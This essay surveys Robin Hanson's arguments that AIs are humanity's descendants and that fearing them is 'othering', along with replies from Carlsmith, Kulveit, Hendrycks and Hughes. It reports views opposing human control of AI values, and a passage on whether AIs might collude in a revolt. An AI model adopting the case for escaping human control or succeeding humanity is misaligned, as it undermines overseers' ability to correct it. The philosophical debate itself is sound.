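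Another objection is that calling AIs our descendants doesn't show that we should treat them as such. The person who reposted the 2012 comment on "Intelligence Explosion" replied beneath it that you can call a nuclear weapon design or a computer virus our child, but you wouldn't then treat it like one. Hanson would need to show that AIs resemble children in the ways that matter. If we can choose how much AIs resemble descendants, he would also need to explain why we should build the ones that resemble them more. His later criteria are a reasonable response to the first demand, since they explain why a bomb deserves no indulgence. But they depend on what the bomb inherits and does, which we could also assess in an AI without calling it a descendant.

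### Does selection tell us what to want?

Even if selection favours creatures that indulge their AI descendants, that doesn't mean we should indulge ours. Selection also favours having as many surviving children as possible, but few people think contraception is wrong for that reason. A reader of Hanson's post on descendants said that people care about human descendants because of instinct and tradition, and that calling AIs descendants doesn't extend that care to them.

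Hanson's argument works better as a diagnosis of fear. If your alarm about AI comes from an instinct for dealing with rival tribes, and AIs aren't a rival tribe, you have a reason to distrust the alarm. This works against someone who has only the alarm, but it doesn't answer someone who has an argument that AIs will be dangerous. A reader of *Defy Your Neck Hairs* pointed out that humans also evolved to fear predators and parasites, and that fear would be appropriate if an AI behaved like a parasite. In the same post, Hanson anticipates the reply that morality matters, not what evolution favors. He answers that few moral analysts would put raw fear of "the other" first. But that is a charge of prejudice, which doesn't depend on whether AIs are our descendants.

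Hanson approaches the question differently in *Which Of Your Origins Are You?* He begins by observing that most people absorb the values of their local culture and mix them with their genetic personality. His central question, which McCluskey quotes, is how much you now embrace of what made you the way you are, and how much you reject as random error. At one extreme, you could endorse every accident that shaped your choices. At the other, you could see yourself mainly as a product of natural selection, of both genes and memes, whose core value is to keep succeeding in that selection. Anything in you that won't help your descendants in the long run would then be an error to detect and reject.

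McCluskey, writing at Bayesian Investor, is sympathetic to Hanson. He thinks that most of what people call their deepest values are means to other ends, and that the more specific our demands on the far future are, the less likely we are to get what we want. He suspects that Yudkowsky's wish to preserve human values began as a means to success and became an end. He says this doesn't make the wish wrong, but it is harder to satisfy than Hanson's, so he tries to nudge his own values a little toward Hanson's.

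This is sensible advice for someone who is undecided, but being easy to satisfy isn't much of a reason to hold a value, since the easiest person to satisfy would be someone who wanted nothing. Selection and accident helped produce both the urge to win and the love of music, so it is also unclear why the first should count as the real you and the second as an error. At that extreme, you would have to be content with a successor that came from us and kept spreading, even if it had lost everything else about us. McCluskey doesn't go nearly that far, and would prefer a world of ems to the AIs we are on track to build.

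He also noticed that Hanson sounds more worried about alien values when the successors are Amish or Orthodox Jews.

### Cultural drift

That worry is part of Hanson's main subject of the last few years, cultural drift. He uses the term for changes in shared norms that selection no longer corrects, so that a culture becomes worse at sustaining itself. He explained it at length to the podcaster Ivan in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. Competition quickly improves habits that can vary within a culture, such as which software a firm uses. Other habits, such as norms about marriage and parenting, have to be shared, so they can improve only when whole cultures differ and the ones with better norms outlast the rest.

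Hanson pictures each culture as a point in a space of possible ways of life. Cultures thrive in one region of that space, and the region moves as the world changes. Cultures keep up with it if there are many of them, selection is strong, the region moves slowly, and they don't drift much on their own. By his account, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures in 1700, each with about a thousand people. Famine, disease or war soon removed any that went badly wrong. The economy grew very slowly, and most people tried to live as their parents had.

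All four conditions have since got worse. Nations absorbed the villages, and elites everywhere now share much the same culture. Wealth and peace protect cultures from their mistakes. The economy grows dozens of times faster, and people admire those who set out to change society. Hanson's clearest evidence of a problem is falling fertility, because a rich, healthy and peaceful species would normally grow. The On Memetics blogger agrees that culture is lowering fertility but objects to the word "drift", which in biology means change without selection. The blogger thinks selection is working well for memes that spread by diverting people's time and resources from having children.

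Hanson expects our civilisation to peak and decline, much as Rome did, and insular groups with high fertility to replace it. He told Ivan that the Amish number about 400,000 and would dominate in another couple of centuries if they kept doubling every twenty years. That is too soon, because at that rate they would number about 410 million after two centuries and would need nearly three to match the world's present population. They could dominate earlier only if everyone else declined a great deal.

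### Does he now mind when values change?

Ivan asked Hanson why he suddenly cared after welcoming AI descendants for so long. Hanson said his first priority is for something to continue from us. After that, he thinks people should choose the few things they care about most and attach them to something that will survive. With AI, too, he would ask which future we prefer and push toward it.

Most of this is consistent if the standard is adaptiveness, the ability to last and spread. When farmers replaced foragers, selection still tested the new norms, so Hanson can accept that change and criticize today's untested norms. The same standard appears in the title of his interview, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, for The Trajectory's series on which minds deserve to succeed humanity.

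But adaptiveness can't explain why Hanson minds being replaced by the Amish, who are thriving by that measure. He minds because they don't value open intellectual inquiry, which he values most in our culture. He told Info-Tech that we should be sad if our descendants threw away democracy, gender equality and open inquiry, even if they rediscovered them thousands of years later. He is entitled to this preference, but it is much like Scott Alexander's willingness to defend his own values because they are his, so Hanson can hardly call it a mistake when other people feel the same way about AIs.

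### Letting capitalism shape AI cultures

In July 2026 Hanson told Ivan that capitalism could fix cultural drift among humans if we let it run the parts of life we now protect from it. For instance, a company that could raise children and sell them at eighteen would raise a great many. He knows that most people hate this idea, but in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he observes that they seem much more willing to let capitalism run the world of AIs, where competition could keep cultures adaptive. He thinks this could fail if people love AIs so much that they protect them from the market, or hate them so much that they require them to follow human culture. He hopes people will see AIs as "neither sacred nor Satanic". In another Overcoming Bias post, he says drift might end soon after AIs replace humans wholesale in the economy.

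Hanson himself sees a weakness in this plan. He told Info-Tech that if AIs all inherit our world culture, they will have too little variety and may drift as we do. The tight cluster that Zhang and colleagues found suggests this could happen despite competition, since those models came from competing firms in several countries. Hanson also told Ivan that he isn't convinced capitalism has much use for open inquiry, which is what he most wants to save, so the plan might not save it.

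Readers of the July post complained that "adaptive" kept changing meaning. One, on Overcoming Bias, separated several senses. A culture can be good at spreading itself, or good at helping its members have surviving children. An AI can be good at earning money for its owner, who then runs more copies of it, or good for human culture. These senses often conflict. The same reader noted that rich capitalist countries have low birth rates, and that nuclear weapons can be adaptive for a nation while making everyone less safe. Another reader asked why we would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out.

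Hanson could reply that he always means the same thing, the ability to make more of one's own kind. But then he has to say what the kind is. He calls falling fertility a failure because there will be fewer humans, and he told Info-Tech that a population explosion among AIs would plausibly solve the fertility problem. More AIs would solve it only if AIs and humans belong to one lineage. Anyone who doubts that AIs are our descendants has no reason to think that a growing number of profitable machines solves the problem of a shrinking human population.

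## Is preferring human values a prejudice?

Hanson mostly suspects that people who refuse to count AIs as family just dislike outsiders, though they may have good reasons. He calls this dislike othering, which means treating a group as alien and threatening because it is different. He sees it as an extreme case of partiality, the habit of giving more weight to some beings or values because they are one's own.

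At least three attitudes could lead someone to oppose AI successors. One person may favour human beings because they are human. Another may care about traits such as love and curiosity, and be glad to find them in anyone. A third may fear strangers because they are unfamiliar.

These people would disagree about two imaginary futures in which humans have died out peacefully. In one, kind and curious machines run the world. In the other, machines that feel nothing keep empty houses spotless and in perfect repair. The houses come from a reader of *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias. The reader thought that a Neolithic hunter-gatherer shown the modern world would find most of it incomprehensible, but could care about it after seeing that it had families, love and beauty. A future of empty houses, in the reader's view, would have none of these.

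| Attitude | Kind, curious machines | Spotless, empty houses |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring one's own kind | A terrible loss, because no humans are left | The same loss |
| Favouring certain values, whoever holds them | Mostly good | Almost worthless |
| Fearing strangers for being strange | Frightening | Nobody there to fear |

Only the person who cares about values strongly prefers the kind machines to the empty houses. Someone who merely fears strangers might even prefer the houses, because they look familiar. So an argument that discredits the fear of strangers might not weaken the case for caring about values.

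### Hanson's evidence for othering

In 2023 Hanson invited people to discuss AI risk with him because the two sides seemed not to be engaging with each other's arguments. He had read about a forecasting study in which the median AI expert gave a 3.9 percent chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 humans alive by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong prediction record, gave 0.38 percent. Hanson had also heard a rumour that the study covered four dangers, and that AI was the only one on which long discussion failed to narrow the gap.

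After more than a dozen conversations about AI risk, Hanson wrote in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, on Overcoming Bias, that the best single factor he could find to explain the disagreement was that "some of us 'other' the AIs more". People who are partial to their own race, sex or nation tend to think worse of outsiders' motives and abilities, and to believe that the members of each group share some essence. Hanson saw the same pattern in people who worry about AI. They expect a human core to keep future human values within bounds, and they credit today's peace to goodwill, where he would credit law and competition. They also expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at plotting together, and they give AI experiences less moral weight. He argued that it would be puzzling for these views to go together unless partiality was an important cause.

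But views can also go together because one is a reason for another. If you conclude that training gives developers poor control over an AI's goals, you will expect stranger values, more deception and a higher chance of revolt, however you feel about machines. Hanson's own views about human values, AIs and the law go together too. He suggests a psychological cause, that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him more tolerant of unusual styles of thought, but adds that this doesn't obviously make him wrong. That is fair, but his opponents can say the same about whatever makes them less tolerant.

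Hanson traces partiality toward humans to our evolved wariness of rivals. He thinks we generalize this wariness, siding with "us" more strongly the more different "they" seem, and AIs seem about as different as anything can.

Hanson was still making the charge of prejudice in September 2026. He begins *Don't Other AIs* (Hanson, 2026) by asking the chatbot Grok to summarize the usual human pattern of othering.

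### Carlsmith's reconstruction

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (2024), takes the accusation seriously and tries to state it as an argument:

1. People worried about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are likelier to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and likelier to have values that would leave the future with almost no value.
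2. In fact, AIs are no likelier than future humans to do or be any of this.
3. So the greater fear of AIs is best understood as arbitrary partiality toward one's own group.

Carlsmith thinks the argument depends mostly on whether the second claim is true. He finds Hanson's case for it thin, because an AI that developers train to fit into the human economy might not have values much like ours. Hanson also assumes that laws protecting humans would still bind AIs that held most of the hard power. Even if the second claim were true, the conclusion would need more support, since people can misjudge a danger, such as the risk of flying, without being prejudiced.

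Carlsmith also points out that the people most afraid of AI are often willing to care about its welfare. Yudkowsky and those who agree with him don't object to a mind being made of silicon, and would care about a machine that could be happy. This fits poorly with Hanson's one-factor model, which predicts that the most frightened people will give AI experiences the least weight. The model also doesn't easily explain people who regard chatbots as glorified autocomplete, since they neither fear AIs nor give them moral weight.

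Fear of someone different isn't always a form of hatred. Carlsmith imagines a man called Bob, who differs from you in that he likes murder. If Bob gains a lot of power, you can reasonably protect your babies and try to stop him. Carlsmith grants that people have often mistaken harmless outsiders for killers, but says that liberal tolerance "has never been a blank check". He adds that the usual arguments against racism appeal to something people share, such as common humanity or the capacity to suffer. Those arguments don't cover everything, which is why you can own a laptop but not a person. Hanson would have to say what AIs share with us to show that the arguments cover them too.

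A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought Carlsmith had missed part of Hanson's criticism, because Hanson also objects to picturing AIs as one bloc with a common interest in defeating humans. The commenter wrote that smart people could in principle band together and overpower everyone else, but they don't see themselves as a side and have little to gain from becoming one. An AI planning a revolt would have to reveal its plan to others, and any of them might expose it. An AI whose job was to catch deception in other AIs would have no particular reason to join the revolt.

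This is a good objection to stories that treat a million copies of a model as one character, but it is less reassuring about how humans would fare. Another commenter replied that it assumes many reliably aligned AIs, and that without them the result might look much the same to us even if the AIs never united. European empires fought one another for centuries in the Americas, and their rivalry didn't save the peoples whose land they took. Copies of one model may also trust one another more easily than smart people do, because they have the same training.

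### Caring about which traits survive

A reader of *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* suspected that Hanson and his opponents were imagining different things. Hanson pictures AIs with beliefs, values and styles of thought. The reader wrote that many of his opponents picture a thoughtless process that optimises something, and would mourn a future in which automated factories kept building self-driving Teslas with no humans around. If that is right, the two sides disagree largely about whether AI successors would be the kind of beings anyone could be prejudiced against.

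In his 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay "Should the Future Be Human?", Scott Alexander, who had earlier defended his own "provincial" values against the em world, gave a fuller account of what he wanted to survive. He starts from a quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist for siding with humans against digital life. Alexander wants to know whether the successors would be conscious, exist as individuals, and have anything like art, philosophy or curiosity, but he doesn't insist on human bodies. He thinks some of these traits might appear in any capable mind, since even a mind that only wants factories has to learn physics, but he sees no similar reason for it to enjoy music.

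Almost all of this concerns values and traits, so Alexander could welcome the kind machines and reject the empty houses. He also imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the solar system. He would still want to resist if the aliens were conscious individuals who loved art. This needn't be prejudice either, because we would resist a human army that came to do the same.

Hanson counts doubts about AI consciousness among the signs of othering. History gives this some support, since people have often played down the suffering of those they wanted to exploit. But language models learn from human writing, which is full of talk about feelings, so they could produce such talk whether or not they felt anything. That makes an AI's description of its own pain weaker evidence than a human's. Someone who doubts AI consciousness for this reason, and would change their mind given better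 evidence, isn't othering AIs, though someone who had decided in advance that no evidence could count would be.

### Control and enslavement

Hanson also objects to the controls that frightened people want to impose. In 2012 he used the phrase "value totalitarianism" to criticize the wish to settle descendants' values completely before they exist. *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* is about minds that already exist. Hanson says that we teach children when they are young, but as adults they are free to change the culture, and eventually their influence outweighs ours. Many people are horrified at giving digital minds the same freedom. They want to keep these minds servile and stop their cultures from departing from the dominant human one, which to Hanson looks a lot like slavery.

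The reader with the empty houses asked what would make a digital mind a slave. The reader thought that if a human, by some accident of biology, wanted only to clean houses for almost no pay, letting them do so wouldn't be slavery, and forbidding it might be cruel. The reader was less sure whether anyone should deliberately create such a person. Hanson agreed that cleaning houses for subsistence wages isn't slavery. His key test is whether digital minds are allowed to evolve their own culture.

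The test fits Hanson's concern with cultural drift, but it doesn't fit slavery well. Enslaved Africans in the Americas created new religions, languages and music. A plantation owner who had encouraged this would still have owned people whom he could sell or whip. Slavery is done to individuals, and a group's freedom to change its culture doesn't give any member the right to leave. The test could also be too strict, because a law that stopped AIs from killing humans would restrict their culture without enslaving anyone.

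The charge of totalitarianism faces a different difficulty because developers can't avoid shaping an AI's values. They choose what it learns from and which behaviour to reward. If they don't aim for good values, the result will depend on the data and on what customers will pay for, and the AI will have had no more say than if they did. Carlsmith illustrates this with a boulder rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who only wants to make paperclips. If you divert it toward another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed.

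Carlsmith admits in a footnote that current training isn't much like creating a mind from scratch and raises more serious worries about brainwashing. Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, then to behave as they want. If the first stage had already produced something with wishes of its own, the second might be closer to re-educating Sally than to creating Bill. Hanson's objection would then have some force, but only if the model was already someone who could be re-educated.

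Hanson often points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. Carlsmith answers that almost any creature is glad of the process that gave it its values. A future species that wanted to maximise suffering would also be glad we hadn't interfered. He thinks we should ask whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad they hadn't made us more Greek. If we could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he thinks reason has had little to do with how values change. He seems to believe that the Greeks would be horrified by us even after careful thought, and that we should still follow their example and leave the future alone, but Carlsmith asks why that would be good.

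This doesn't mean that anyone should fix the future's values in detail. Carlsmith wants to leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection, and he shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling those who come later. The reader with the empty houses also wanted successors who could keep changing and growing. People who want this want much less than total control, though they would still rule out a great many possible minds.

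Hanson's charge of partiality is stronger when applied to how people may treat the minds they do create. In *Tool Vs. Companion Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias, he compares AIs to animals, which people mostly treat as either food or pets. Americans ban eating dogs and horses and require humane slaughter for most livestock, but not for poultry. He observes that many people want to be free to delete tool minds without considering how those minds feel about it, but want rules that make everyone treat companion minds with respect. He predicts that rules will distinguish the two. If a tool and a companion could suffer equally, protecting only the companion would be a clear case of the partiality he complains about.

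### Critics of AI succession

Critics have recently attacked successionism, the belief that AIs should replace humans, without naming Hanson. His views only partly match that belief. He expects AIs to displace us and thinks we should be fairly relaxed about it, but he wants law to protect the humans who remain.

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) is mostly about why successionist beliefs might spread, rather than whether they are true. People who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous and also want to think of themselves as good. A story in which replacement is noble or inevitable relieves the tension. Kulveit expects such stories to borrow older ideas, including that AIs are our children and that defending humanity is a kind of bigotry. These are close to Hanson's two main themes, but the explanation fits him poorly because he had left AI research long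 before he began comparing AIs to children. Kulveit's method is also much like Hanson's. Each explains why the other side finds its view comfortable, which can't show that the view is false.

One of the direct arguments in Kulveit's appendix does apply to Hanson. Kulveit accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might someday be desirable, then acting as though they had shown that whatever succession happens by default will be good. Hanson's comparison with past generations supports the modest claim, but an argument about descendants in general can't settle whether the AIs that companies are now building would make worthy successors.

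Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a more political attack in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). The essay is mainly about utilitarians at AI companies who want to maximise total wellbeing and give no special weight to humans. If AIs could feel more pleasure than humans from the same resources, this view would favour giving the AIs everything. Hanson's argument doesn't depend on AIs being blissful, so this criticism doesn't apply to him. The essay is more relevant to Hanson when it accuses accelerationists, who want to speed up technological change, of surrendering to whatever natural selection favours. Hanson does value the ability to last and spread, though he has other preferences too.

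Hendrycks proposes an alternative, "Eigenism", in which you care about others' wellbeing in proportion to how closely connected you are to them. Under this view, parents can justifiably love their own children most, and humans can extend some concern to AIs without giving them control of the world. But people often feel more connected to their own race or sex, so such a theory has to explain why those connections don't justify greater concern. Its implications also depend on what counts as a connection. If inherited culture counts, Hanson could argue that AIs trained on centuries of human writing are very closely connected to us.

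James Hughes is the hardest of these critics to accuse of disliking strange minds, because he has spent more than thirty years arguing that moral standing should depend on sentience and consciousness, whatever the species. Yet Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, calls for a "conservative immigration policy" for machines. He would admit those prepared to live with us in rough equality under moral codes that both sides can understand, and expand their legal status as they earned trust. He answers successionists in general by arguing that widening the moral circle doesn't oblige its members to let a newcomer murder or subjugate them.

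The comparison with immigration seems to invite Hanson's charge, since fear of foreigners is a standard example of othering. Hughes, who supports very open borders for people, acknowledges the irony. He argues that we know what human migrants are, while even the people building machine minds admit they don't know what those are. This is a reason for caution that evidence could remove. The cases also differ because turning away a migrant leaves an existing person worse off, while deciding not to build a certain kind of AI turns nobody away. That second difference no longer holds once such an AI exists and can suffer.

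### Who is prejudiced?

One way to tell the attitudes apart is to ask what would change a person's mind. Someone worried about conduct should relax if AIs kept respecting human rights long after they could safely have stopped. Someone worried about values should relax on learning that the machines were kind and curious. Hanson's charge doesn't apply to either person, because neither objects to AIs merely for being different. It does apply to someone who would still fear the machines after seeing all such evidence, because they were still strange.

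People who simply favour humans are harder to judge. Most of us think a mother may rescue her own child from a fire before a stranger's, but may not steal the other child's medicine. By the same standard, someone can want humanity to continue and decline to build its replacement without being a bigot. The preference becomes a prejudice when someone uses it as an excuse to ignore a machine's suffering.
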